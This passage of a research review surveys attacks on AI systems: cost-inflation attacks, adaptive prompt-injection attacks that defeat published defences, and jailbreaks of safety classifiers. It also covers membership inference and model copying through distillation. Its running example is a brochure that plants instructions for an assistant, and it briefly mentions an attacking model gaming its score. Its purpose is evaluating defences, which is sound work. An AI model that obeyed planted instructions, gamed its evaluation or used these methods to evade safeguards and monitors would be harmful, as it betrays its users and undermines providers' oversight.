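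*OverThink* reports that, under attack, OpenAI's o1 model used 13 times as many reasoning tokens as normal on one set of factual questions, FreshQA, and 46 times as many on another, SQuAD. (Zhou and colleagues give 18 times for FreshQA, from an earlier version of *OverThink*.) The SQuAD multiple is larger because o1 averaged between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every set under attack, but normally needed only 160 for a SQuAD question, compared with 570 for a FreshQA one.

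Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens per question under attack, which would cost about 20 cents at the paper's quoted price of $50 per million tokens. If the roofing firm's brochure came up in a thousand questions, the construction company would pay about $195 for that reasoning and wait longer for answers.

Tools allow much larger attacks. Suppose a model looks things up with an outside tool, and the software resends everything the tool has returned each time it calls the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the total input in *Persistent Billable State* as:

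N·P + (N(N − 1)/2)·T

N is the number of calls to the model, P the length of the original prompt and T the length of each tool result. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 2,000 tokens each, ten calls use 100,000 input tokens and twenty use 400,000. A malicious tool can therefore run up costs by returning long results that suggest another lookup.

In 243 runs on six families of models, the worst session used 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call. The most expensive session cost $3.40, while a normal one cost at most 2.5 cents. That is much less alarming than the multiplier, though it could matter to a company running thousands of sessions a day.

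Laboratory figures may also overstate the effect of attacks on deployed systems. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) increased the cost of a query by up to 658 times, but it used an emulator with prepared tool responses. An early version of *Clawdrain* (2026), cited by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, found an increase of six to seven times in a setting close to production. The attacks differ, so the comparison is rough. *Clawdrain* also notes that little evidence from deployed systems exists for its kind of attack, in which the instructions come from an add-on.

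### Defences against cost attacks

There are other defences against cost attacks besides PD3F, the system that slows down suspicious users, and *OverThink* tested some obvious ones. Three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts did not flag the puzzles. Using a language model to remove irrelevant text stopped the extra reasoning when the attacker had fitted the puzzle to the document, but the model also removed useful text, which reduced accuracy by about half.

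Paraphrasing the document worked better as a defence than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper calls its defences largely ineffective, but after paraphrasing, the fitted puzzles increased reasoning by only 1.5 times, and generic puzzles no longer increased it. However, accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%, which may be too large a loss for a company that needs correct answers about contracts.

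Zhang, Xia and colleagues instead limit the length of the prompt, how fast it grows, the number of repeated calls and the total spending. When they replayed 41 recorded attacks under three settings, the limits contained all of them. But with a fixed limit of 10 cents, only 13 of 24 legitimate tasks succeeded. When the software allowed more spending for tasks that were making progress, 22 succeeded. Replaying recorded attacks is a static test, since the attacker cannot respond to the limits. An attacker who knew how the software measured progress might be able to fake progress.

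Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also cap token use in *Bounded Autonomy*, and report that legitimate tasks still work if the software enforcing the cap is trustworthy. *SHIELD* (2026) uses a separate language model to detect prompts that consume excessive resources, and leaves adaptive attacks on that model as an open problem. The designers of these defences have tested them, but independent attempts to bypass them are still missing.

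We also don't know how many companies use such limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories of tools that connect to language models and found a visible safeguard in only 71. But they argue that the limits belong in the software that calls the tools, and the scan covered mostly the tools, so it may be weak evidence of how well protected the calling software is.

Motive is the least examined part of these threat models. The roofing firm gains nothing from wasting its customer's money, and could use the same brochure to get a favourable answer about its warranty. A rival or saboteur might have a reason, but providers and resellers most clearly profit from extra tokens. Research on cost attacks has mostly assumed that the attacker is an outsider.

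### What standards and laws cover

Zhou and colleagues compared the main security frameworks clause by clause, including the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. The 2026 edition came out in August. According to Lambros and Wilson, it lists the same ten risks in a new order and folds some narrower risks into them, so the comparison should still hold. The table below shows how five of the frameworks treat cost attacks and service integrity.

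| Framework | Cost attacks | Service integrity |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Listed as "Unbounded Consumption" | Only malicious components from suppliers |
| MITRE ATLAS | Listed as "Cost Harvesting" and "Denial of ML Service" | Only a compromised supply chain |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile | Not listed as a risk | Only third-party components |
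| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation | General management controls | General management controls |
| EU AI Act | Not among the attacks in Article 15 | Only poisoned pretrained components |

None of the five frameworks requires a provider or reseller to let customers verify which model answered or how many tokens it used, so a company could follow all five and still be unable to check its bill. The frameworks do cover suppliers, but they mainly address the risk that a component is malicious. A cheaper model that works as designed is not malicious in that sense, even if the customer paid for a better one.

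The EU AI Act's security requirements are also narrow. Article 15 will require resistance to poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, but only for systems the law classes as high-risk. Article 55 requires adversarial testing and cybersecurity from providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A construction company's document assistant may well not count as high-risk, and the Article 55 obligations fall on the model's provider rather than the company.

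### Should research wait for real attacks?

If researchers studied only attacks with documented victims, they would miss attacks that victims cannot see, and they would start studying the others only after someone had been harmed. Zhou and colleagues describe how researchers recovered some of the parameters of production models for less than $20, using detailed probabilities that the service returned. Providers then restricted that feature without waiting for a real theft to show that it was dangerous.

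The survey by Grosse and colleagues also supports this argument. They criticise academic threat models for being too generous to attackers, but they found real systems exposed to every attack they considered. An attack that is rare today because it needs too many queries may become common once somebody finds a way to use fewer.

This is a good reason to study unseen attacks, but not to study all of them equally. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds more work on attacks than on defences in several parts of the field, and argues for rewarding defence research more. Another demonstration of a cost attack with a larger multiplier would add little compared with a test of a production service's spending limits against an attacker who knows them.

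Attacks that have not yet been seen in practice deserve the most attention when a fix would take years or need the provider's cooperation. A customer can cap its spending within a week, though some tasks will go unfinished. But it has only statistical tests to check from outside whether the provider has substituted a different model. If work on stronger checks waited for a substitution scandal, customers would be poorly protected while providers built them.

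Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. That argument holds for a spam filter that faces thousands of clumsy spammers. It is weaker for language models, where an attack is often text that anyone can copy. Zhou and colleagues cite a collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts found in circulation, and a person can paste one into a chatbot without understanding why it works.

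## Do published defences survive attackers who know how they work?

Published defences usually fail when outside researchers retest them with attacks designed to defeat them. Designers seldom run such tests in full. Only 5 of the 20 behaviour defences in Zhou and colleagues' sample had a full test of this kind.

The attacker has the advantage of choosing an attack after the defender has chosen a defence, as when the roofing firm rewrites its brochure to pass the construction company's filter. Computer security researchers have long assumed this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A static test falls well short of that standard because it only shows whether a defence stops existing attacks.

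### How an adaptive test works

Most adaptive attacks on language models repeat four steps, which Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each one by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses the results to update how it writes the next ones. The roofing firm could do this by hand. It would write ten versions of the brochure, run them through a copy of the assistant, keep the two that came closest to working, and write ten more like them.

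Attempts to break a defence are hard to score. If every attempt fails, a yes-or-no result doesn't show the attacker which attempts came closer, so Nasr and colleagues had a second language model rate them from 1 to 10. Automatic scores can also mislead. In one experiment the attacking model learned to raise its score without defeating the defence, so the team checked all its reported successes by hand.

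Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to decide which words to change, so they need access to the model itself. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that score well. Search attacks use a language model to rewrite the best attempts so far. In the fourth kind, people read the system's responses and try something else. The team argues that nobody should call a defence robust if any of the four beats it. A defence that survives all four may still fail against a better attack.

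### Image classifiers and suspicious queries

Researchers learned the value of adaptive tests from work on image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues recall that leading conferences kept publishing defences against altered images, and that other researchers kept breaking them with variants of simple, known attacks, notably in papers from 2018 and 2020. One approach did give real protection. It trained the classifier on altered images that an attack algorithm generated afresh during training, and it worked only against the kinds of alteration used.

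Many of those attackers had a copy of the model. A customer of a hosted service can only send queries, and some researchers hoped this would make hosted models easier to defend. An attacker without the model has to search for a successful attack by sending many slightly different versions of one image, and a provider can watch for that. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries to detect this pattern.

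*Blacklight* (2020) developed the idea into a system that stores a compact fingerprint of every query from every account and rejects any new query that closely resembles an old one. Attacks needed thousands of queries, and the system often detected them after a handful. The system clears its store once a day, and its designers calculated that an attacker who waited for each clearance would need about three years to finish an attack.

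Three years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues retested Blacklight and three similar systems in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). They modified six standard attacks so that the attacks adjusted to the defence's responses. For every combination of defence and data set in their main comparison, at least one modified attack succeeded in 99% of cases or more. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the modification raised one attack's success rate from 0% to 100%, using about 10,500 queries on average. The extra queries needed to get around the defences would have cost between $1 and $18 on commercial services.

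Blacklight's designers had tested it against several countermeasures that an adaptive attacker might use, and it had held up. A designer's own adaptive test can therefore be too weak, perhaps because someone who has just built a defence has little wish to see it fail. Feng and colleagues' results also suggest that Blacklight was less secure than its reputation implied. They write that it stopped every attack even when the attacker disguised each query by rotating or shifting the image, but in their own results one of the six disguised attacks succeeded 14% to 33% of the time.

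### Twelve defences for language models

Language-model researchers largely went back to testing defences against fixed sets of attacks. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

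The difference can be large, as a test of two defences used together shows. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model trained to ignore instructions planted in outside text. Spotlighting marks the outside text in a prompt so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. The team tested the combination on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does simulated office work with tools such as email while some of the text it reads contains planted instructions.

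With Spotlighting in place, AgentDojo's own attack, a fixed template, succeeded in 1% of the scenarios, or about one of the 80. The search attack, which could try up to 800 texts per scenario, succeeded in 99%, or about 79 of the 80, and typically needed 37 tries when it succeeded. Without Spotlighting, the figures for the same model were 5% and 96%, so the defence removed most of the remaining risk from the fixed template but made no useful difference against the search attack.

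The table shows seven of the defences on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is the share of AgentDojo's office tasks that the model completed.

| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Search attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
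| Protect AI | Filter trained on known attacks | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter trained on known attacks | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter trained on known attacks | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Checks whether outside text triggers actions without the user's request | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard did best against the search attack, but the model completed only about half as many tasks with it in place. The attacks succeeded in at least 96% of cases against four of the other five defences, including MetaSecAlign on its own. Against the fifth, Data Sentinel, the attacker could make the model do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy.

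OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The static template never worked on it, with or without a defence, so a static test could not have shown any difference between the defences. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness, but their figures for this model do not support that. However, the search attack ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a good deal from run to run.

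In tests of the MELON defence on Llama 3.3, the static template succeeded in 23% of scenarios. A search attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded in 76%, and one designed with the paper and the code succeeded in 95%. Most of the improvement in this case came from being able to keep trying, so MELON would still have failed in most scenarios if its design had stayed secret.

The human test was a public contest with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants did not know which defence they faced, if any, and between them they beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The search attack relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, so stronger models may since have narrowed the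 gap.

### Other tests of prompt-injection defences

Seven months earlier, a smaller study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had reached a similar result. They tested eight defences on 100 cases and got past each one more than half the time. One filter flagged 61% of the original attacks but no more than 10% of the adaptive ones. The study used two small models and gave the attacker full access to the model and the defence. The roofing firm would not have that access to a commercial service, so the result is stronger evidence of how fragile the defences are than of how often they would fail in use.

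More recent figures show a narrower gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared each defence's worst result under static attacks with its worst under adaptive ones. The average worst result rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones on a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a small Llama model. The true gaps may be even smaller, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks ran on 40 that the team had picked because they were vulnerable.

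He and colleagues also propose their own defence, RETA, which trains the model to check before each action whether it follows from what the user asked for. Six kinds of automated adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time. The average success rates on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%, equivalent to 7 and 9 successes in 240 attacks. This record is much better than that of most defences, but RETA's designers ran the test themselves, as Blacklight's did.

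A benchmark's attacks can also stop working as models improve. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) ran 40 AgentDojo cases on GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, and no attack succeeded, even without a defence. They then had a language model rewrite the cases so that the planted instructions fitted the user's topic and applied only under certain conditions. With no defence, 7 of the 40 new attacks succeeded. These attacks were less familiar, but they were not tuned against any defence, so this was still a static test.

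### AI systems that run the tests

Human contests are expensive and hard to repeat every time a provider updates its model. Language models can now do much of the work of attacking, diagnosing failures and trying again. *IterInject* (2026), for example, gives an attacking model a diagnosis of why each attempt failed, and adds what it learns to a collection that started with 27 strategies from a public contest.

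*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that a short test can miss a defence's weakness. The researchers hid three passwords in a system prompt and had an attacking model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, the attacker had not obtained all three passwords against any of the defences. When the researchers allowed up to 500 rounds, every individual defence that relied on the model's judgement failed, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. The attacker's scores typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped.

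Deep and colleagues report that one defence, ordinary software that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the six runs of 5,000 that they describe would total 30,000. The result is also weaker than it seems, because the scoring program searched for the same text that the filter blocked. If a response had conveyed a password in some other form, the filter would have let it through and the program would not have counted it as a leak. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

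The study includes a rare test of defences in combination. With every defence except the output filter running together, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked fragments of the instructions, and none leaked a password. Most of these defences had failed completely on their own. Nasr and colleagues are more pessimistic about combining defences, because their attacks still got through several filters used together. The password test combined different kinds of defence, which may be why they worked better together.

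### Privacy defences and the most exposed records

Another problem with tests of privacy defences is that they have reported averages, which can look good even when a model exposes a few people completely. Suppose a model trained on 25,000 patient records reveals for certain that one patient was among them, and nothing about the others. On average, an attacker can identify 0.004% of the records, so the model looks almost perfectly private even though that patient has no privacy.

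Researchers had already found that weak attacks made these defences look stronger than they were. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) retested two defences against membership inference. The defences' designers had reported attack accuracies of 50% to 52%, close to random guessing, but simpler attacks reached between 58.6% and 74.2%. Song and Mittal also found that the risk differed widely between records, so they proposed a risk score for each one.

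Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured how much more easily an attack can identify some training pictures than others. They used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the same 50,000 pictures, and set the attack to wrongly flag only one in a thousand pictures that were not in the training data. The attack identified 4% of the training pictures overall, but it identified the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. The most exposed pictures were wrongly labelled or unusual, such as a boat on land.

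Few researchers can train 20,000 models to test a defence. Aerni and colleagues therefore trained only 64, and planted 500 records chosen to be as exposed as the worst real ones. They tested five defences this way, adapting the attack to the defence where necessary. The measured leakage was between 2 and more than 50 times higher than estimates based on the average. A defence that trains the final model only on synthetic images fell from most private of the five to second worst, with the attack identifying 72% of the planted records.

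The team then compared the five defences with DP-SGD, the standard method of training with differential privacy. DP-SGD can give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but to keep the model accurate, the researchers added too little noise for the guarantee to be meaningful. It still leaked at least 5.5 times less than any of the five defences with similar accuracy. All these results are from one dataset of small images, and one of the five attacks needed access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted service would not have.

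Later work has supported the focus on unusual records. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that outliers remain exposed even in models that do not fit their training data too closely. Evaluations still commonly report averages, however. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) explain that reliable results for single records can require more models than researchers can practically train. They propose corrections to the usual method that, in their simplest form, need no extra computing.

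Other researchers think the tests exaggerate the danger. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that relying on it leads companies to choose defences that reduce accuracy too much. They may be right about the typical record in a typical data set, but a hospital would still want to know the risk to its most exposed patient. DP-SGD's advantage over the five other defences also does not depend on how common real attacks are.

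### Is the attacker's budget realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. A company might reasonably care about the difficulty, since a roofing firm, for example, will not carry out an attack that takes a month of expert work.

The objection is weak for most of the 12 defences, because the attacks took little effort. When the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed between 14 and 46 tries, depending on the defence. The highest figure for any model and defence was 110.

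Those tries needed feedback, though. The attacker saw how the system responded each time, and in the tests of filters it also saw the filter's confidence score. The roofing firm would get no such feedback from the real assistant. It could practise on a copy, but it would have to guess which model and instructions the construction company uses.

The contest gives some idea of what a defence is worth against people who cannot refine their attacks for long. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of the texts that participants submitted succeeded without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

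1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker would then need about 6 attempts for an even chance of success without MELON, and about 173 with it. MELON therefore raised the number of attempts needed roughly 30-fold, even though the search attack beat it easily. The benefit varied by model, and on one version of GPT-5 the success rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it. PromptGuard showed no such benefit, and on five of the six models tested, a larger share of submissions succeeded with it than without it. These rates are rough because participants chose which challenges to spend their time on.

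A defence that makes attacks harder but not impossible can be worth having when each attempt is slow or risky for the attacker, but it is much less useful when attackers can retry quickly and safely.

### A defence that took longer to break

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have withstood much more testing than most defences. They are separate models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and block it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early prototype was hard to break but refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to run. A later version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the computing required.

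In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to the previous system that is stronger and takes less compute to run. They paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in a set. A method that got answers to more than five counted as a serious failure. The previous system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the first redesign had 2 in 226,000.

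That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the redesign would have had about four failures at the old rate, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. A second redesign had 5 failures in 569,000, almost the same rate as the first, which makes a real improvement more likely. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version in more than 1,700 hours. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic and cost about one-fortieth as much to run as the first redesign.

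Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the second redesign, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers with queries costing a few hundred dollars. However, the attack took experts months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from the bans that would normally follow.

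The task of these classifiers is also easier than filtering out prompt injection. They cover a narrow group of topics that few customers have any reason to ask about, so they can be strict without blocking many legitimate requests. A filter for the construction company's assistant has to distinguish a planted instruction from the many ordinary instructions in contracts and emails. The standards of success also differ, since Nasr and colleagues counted any scenario in which the attacker reached the goal, while Cunningham and colleagues looked for methods that worked on most or all of their questions.

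UK AISI recommends that providers also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, instead of judging each conversation separately. Blacklight applied much the same idea to images. Adaptive attacks defeated Blacklight, so providers should test any such monitoring against an attacker who knows about it before relying on it.

### Limiting what outside text can trigger

Some designs limit what outside text can cause the system to do, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model processes the outside text but cannot change the plan, and ordinary software checks each action against a security policy.

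Suppose an employee asks the construction company's assistant when the roof warranty runs out. The assistant's plan would be to search the files, find the date and report it. If the roofer's brochure contains a hidden instruction to email the contracts to the roofer, the attack fails because the plan has no step for sending email. Rewording the instruction doesn't add that step, so repeated attempts gain little against this kind of design.

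*APEX* (2026) points out that this restriction rules out useful tasks whose plan depends on what the system reads. For example, an employee could not ask the assistant to do whatever the architect's latest email requests, because the planner would have to read the email first.

An attacker can also feed false information to a system that follows a fixed plan. *SPA* (2026) explains that the system may follow the right steps while using a value that the attacker chose, such as a bank account number. The roofer's brochure could state the wrong warranty date. *PlanGuard* (2026), which compares an assistant's actions with a plan made in isolation, argues that its design would resist even an attacker who knew all about it, but concedes a similar weakness. If the user says "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that a payment is expected but cannot check the amount or the recipient.

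The large adaptive tests left out CaMeL and two similar systems. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because the attacks in most of their scenarios would have been bound to fail, and He and colleagues excluded them for a related reason. A fair test would use tasks in which outside text legitimately affects what the system does next, because an attacker could try to exploit that influence.

Chang and colleagues also tested CaMeL on their 40 rewritten cases, but did not adapt the attacks to it. One attack succeeded, compared with seven without a defence, but the system completed only 11 of the 40 tasks users had asked for. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, let three attacks through and completed 36 tasks. On those figures, most companies would choose PromptArmor. But an attacker who tuned the text against it might do much better, because PromptArmor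 has to detect an attack to stop it.

Some researchers are trying to replace testing with proof for these designs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives formal definitions for systems that plan before they act. Under these definitions, an injection succeeds if it causes an action outside the plan or corrupts a value the plan uses. The definitions also allow for the information that useful work reveals. A reply to a meeting request can acceptably tell the sender when somebody is free, but an injection must not extract a secret the plan would never have released. Such a proof covers every wording an attacker could try, which no number of test attacks can do, but it holds only if the real system behaves like the one in the proof.

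## Can a provider stop others from copying its model?

Someone can copy a hosted model by asking it ordinary questions and collecting the answers. Each answer may be harmless, but collecting many of them harms the provider, so a filter for jailbreaks or planted instructions won't detect the copying. A reseller is especially well placed to collect answers. The construction company's reseller could keep every question the staff ask, along with the provider's answers, and sell them to a firm training a rival model.

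Other copiers go after the parameters themselves, and providers have had more success against them.

### Recovering the parameters

Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models by solving equations. That approach does not reach most of a language model, which has billions of parameters in many layers. The last layer is an exception because it is a single multiplication:

z = W·h

In the equation z = Wh, h is a list of *n* numbers from the earlier layers, W is a fixed table of parameters with one row for each token the model knows, and z is the list of scores the model turns into probabilities. For every prompt, z is a weighted sum of the same *n* columns of W. An attacker who collects these score lists will find that, after the first *n*, each new one is a weighted sum of those already collected. The attacker then knows *n*, the width of the model, and also W, except that its columns are mixed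 together in an unknown way.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used this idea to attack production models, and providers responded by restricting detailed probabilities. Such an attack recovers only one layer, which cannot answer questions by itself. Restricting probabilities does not stop imitators, who need only the text that the provider sells.

### Four kinds of defence against imitation

Providers can try to interfere with this kind of copying, distillation, at four points:

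- *Query detection* looks for suspicious questions before the model answers them.
- *Altering answers* means changing the text so that it still helps a person but teaches a model less.
- *Marking answers* means planting a statistical pattern in them, such as a slight preference for certain words. A model trained on the answers should pick up the pattern, and the provider can look for it later.
- *Lineage testing* requires no preparation. The provider puts a set of questions to a suspect model and counts how often it agrees with the original.

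Marks and lineage tests do not prevent copying, but they could give a provider evidence for a complaint.

Researchers have usually chosen their own models, questions and budget when testing each defence. An attack can then look strong because its designers picked an easy target, as Oliynyk and colleagues pointed out in 2025. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and offers a benchmark, MEA-Bench, that keeps those choices the same within each comparison.

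### Six attacks compared

MEA-Bench uses models that anyone can download, but the attacker sees only their text output. To compare attacks, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the output of a 70-billion-parameter one, normally using 1,000 queries. In all but two attacks, the queries came directly from a pool in which 80% were questions people had typed into chatbots and the rest came from public data sets. The exceptions are Model Leeching, which puts the pool's questions into templates, and QEDKS, which expands three starting questions into 498 templated ones and 499 follow-ups.

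| Attack | How the copy learns | Accuracy on six tests | Similarity to the original's answers | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Learns to prefer the original's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.124 → 0.122 |
| SeqKD | Imitates the original's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Learns only the final answer extracted from each response | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Imitates answers to templates and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
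| LoRD | Repeatedly compares its own attempts with the original's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | Tries to fool a second model that tells the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

A similarity of 1 means the texts are identical, and 0 means they are about as close as unrelated texts. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in a response that repeat earlier ones. SODA further trains the copy that SeqKD produced, and the arrow in its row shows repetition before and after that training.

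The attacks rank differently on different measures because they keep different parts of an answer. Model Leeching discards the original model's wording, so its copy does well on tests but sounds least like the original. QEDKS keeps complete responses, and its copy sounds most like the original but gets fewer questions right. GAD's copy is the best of the six at school maths problems (86%) and the worst on a broad knowledge test (35%), and it repeats itself constantly. A rival laboratory would care most about accuracy, while someone selling a counterfeit assistant might care more about resemblance.

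The scores do not show how much any copy learned, because the paper gives no score for the small model before the attacks. Results at other query budgets suggest that the copies learned little. Four of the attacks reached between 59.9% and 61.7% accuracy with only 100 queries, and using 10,000 raised accuracy for just one of them, by 0.6 points. The small Llama model had already been trained as an assistant, so it could probably answer most of these questions from the start.

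### Ten defences compared

To test the defences, Liu and colleagues switched to Qwen models, with 72 billion parameters in the original and 7 billion in the copy. They tried each defence against at most three of the six attacks.

The query detectors examined questions in batches of 50. Two, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch from QEDKS, whose templates and follow-ups form an unusual pattern. Against SeqKD's questions from the pool, MMD flagged nothing and SEAT flagged one batch in 20. The third detector, PRADA, caught almost nothing from either attack. These detectors can only identify questions that look unusual, and questions from real users do not. A reseller would not have to imitate ordinary users, because its questions would come from its own customers.

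The false-alarm rates are too uncertain to be useful. Each is based on four batches of ordinary questions, and a detector that wrongly flagged half of all such batches would still flag none of the four about 6% of the time.

Altering the answers did little to prevent copying. Antidistillation sampling, which favours words that would mislead a model in training, caused the largest drop in a copy's accuracy, 3.5 percentage points, when used against QEDKS. Against SODA, the copy's accuracy rose slightly.

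Zico Kolter, one of the method's designers, had reported a much larger effect in a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, saying that it reduced a copy's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. That test used worked solutions to maths problems, whereas MEA-Bench's pool is mostly general chat, which may contain less reasoning for the method to disrupt. Kolter also described fragments of computer code appearing in problems about schoolchildren's money, and expected that copiers could get around the method.

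Someone copying a model can also adapt their training to such a defence. On two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, copies trained this way recovered substantially more ability than the usual tests had suggested, and defences that need a lot of computation lost much of their advantage over one that needs little.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, found that one change, leaving out the step-by-step reasoning, seriously damaged the copy. It then solved 31.4% of maths problems instead of 67.8%, but it wrote code as well as before.

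### Why marks disappear

The marks tested in MEA-Bench mostly did not carry over to the copied models. ADFP scored zero or close to it every time. GINSEW's score, which measures how far the planted pattern stands out from noise, was always below 10⁻¹⁹, which is effectively zero.

More worryingly, a method called Radioactivity could lead a provider to accuse a company that had never used its marked answers. Its test estimates how likely a model that had never seen the mark would be to score as high by chance. The estimate was about 1 in 39 million for a QEDKS copy trained on marked answers and 1 in 38 million for a copy trained on unmarked answers. Both figures look like overwhelming proof of training on marked answers, so the test was evidently responding to something other than the mark.

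A mark is a slight bias in wording, so a copy has to learn the original's wording to inherit it. SeqKD's copy barely learned it, with a similarity score of −0.02 in these tests, no better than unrelated text. Its training was also very light, with about 31 small updates to the model, while QEDKS made about 125, each at ten times the learning rate. Marks might survive better in a copy trained more heavily, on millions of answers, but MEA-Bench did not test this.

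The lineage test, DuFFin, also did badly. It counts how often a model gives the same answer as the original on 508 multiple-choice questions, and copies should score higher than models that are not copies. When three copies were each compared with four other models, the copy scored higher in only 2 of the 12 pairs, when guessing would get about six. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because three of the four other models came from the original's developer and so may resemble it. But the fourth, from Mistral, also matched the original more often than two of the copies did.

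### What rewriting costs the copier

A copier who suspects that a model's answers carry a mark can rewrite them before training on them. Liu and colleagues tried a paraphrasing program and a round trip through French. They could not show that either method removes marks, because the copy made with SeqKD had no clear mark to remove. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy by between 0.1 and 3.6 percentage points, and translation by between 5 and 11. The copy's resemblance to the original fell by more than half in every case. The paraphrasing program dates from 2023, so a copier using a current language model might lose less.

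Small differences in the benchmark may be unreliable. SeqKD's copy scored 61.1% in the comparison of attacks but 58.3% in the rewriting tests, with the same two models, the same budget and no defence in both cases. The paper does not explain this 2.8-point gap, which is larger than the effect of almost every attempt to alter answers.

### Copying through thousands of accounts

Real campaigns are far larger than anything in the benchmark. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of making over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and even the smallest of these figures is 15 times MEA-Bench's largest budget.

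Most papers on model copying assume a single attacker whose queries the provider can examine together. In the campaigns that Anthropic described, the average account made only about 670 exchanges, fewer than the 1,000 in MEA-Bench's standard attack. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

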